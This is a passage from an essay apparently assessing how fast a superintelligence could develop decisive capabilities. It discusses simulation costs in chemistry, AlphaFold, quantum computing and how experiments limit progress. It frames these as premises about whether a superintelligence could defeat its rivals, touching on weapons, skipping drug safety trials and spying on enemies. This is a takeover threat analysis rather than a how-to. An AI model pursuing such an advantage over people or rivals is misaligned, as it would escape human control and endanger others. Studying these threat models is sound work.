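| Exact calculation | Roughly squares the cost | Feasible only for very small molecules |
| Coupled cluster, in its standard accurate form | Multiplies the cost by 128 | Too slow for most large molecules, and unreliable for some kinds of bond |
| Density functional theory | Multiplies the cost by about 8 | Errors are hard to predict |
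| Models trained on the results of other methods | Roughly doubles the cost | Unreliable for molecules unlike those in the training data |

Density functional theory describes electrons by their overall density, which is one number for each point in space, however many electrons there are. The theory would be exact if anyone knew the right formula for calculating energy from density. In 2009, Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that an efficient method for computing this formula in every case could also be used to solve a class of problems that are probably hard even for quantum computers. Chemists use approximate formulas instead.

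At room temperature, an energy error of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, roughly a sixtieth of the strength of a typical bond between carbon atoms, changes the predicted speed of a reaction tenfold. Errors of that size are common in density functional theory. The method can still help a chemist choose which of a thousand candidates to try first, and often the chemist needs nothing more from it.

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that the exponential amount of computation needed for exact simulation limits intelligence. Sotala replies in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that neither people nor AI systems reach intelligent conclusions by calculating every possibility. An experienced firefighter, for example, recognises a familiar kind of fire and knows which few details matter.

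Protein structure prediction supports Sotala's answer. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and even in simplified models, finding the best shape for an arbitrary chain is NP-hard. Yet in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins in a test set with close to experimental accuracy. This was possible partly because natural proteins are easier than the worst cases, since a chain that folded too slowly would be useless to a cell. But AlphaFold couldn't have worked without the data it learned from, about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century.

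A quantum computer could represent the electrons in a molecule directly and simulate how they move, using computing resources that grow only polynomially with the size of the molecule. That would remove one of the main obstacles to accurate simulation, though finding a molecule's lowest-energy state could still be hard in the worst case. The planner couldn't use the computer to find out what is in an enemy's warehouse, or which impurities a particular factory leaves in its steel.

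### The pace of experiments

Where simulation isn't accurate enough, someone has to run an experiment. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robots can work day and night, but a powder still has to stay in the furnace for hours. The results also need careful interpretation. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had not made any new materials, partly because its software had mistaken known compounds for new ones.

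Suppose a ten-year project consists of three years of thinking and seven years of waiting for experiments. A system that thought infinitely fast would still need seven years, unless it could do fewer experiments or run them side by side. Running them side by side works well unless each experiment has to build on the result of the last. If each design has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, testing 44 at once gives a 99% chance that at least one works, in the time it takes to test one. Better judgement about which designs to test reduces the number of experiments, even when they must be done in sequence. Raising each design's chance of working from 10% to 50% cuts the number needed for a 99% chance of success from 44 to 7.

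Some delays are easier to avoid than others. An attacker could skip the safety trials that take up much of the time needed to develop a drug. But crops take months to grow, and the only way to find out in a week how a material ages over ten years is to speed up the ageing and hope that the result is the same.

The third premise therefore holds in many fields, but thinking alone can't always produce the knowledge. Finding better algorithms takes only computing power, and AI has found many in a few months. Developing new materials, medicines and weapons also requires measurements, and learning an enemy's plans requires spies or sensors. A superintelligence without laboratories or access to its rivals' secrets could know far more than any human scientist and still lack the facts it needed to defeat those rivals.
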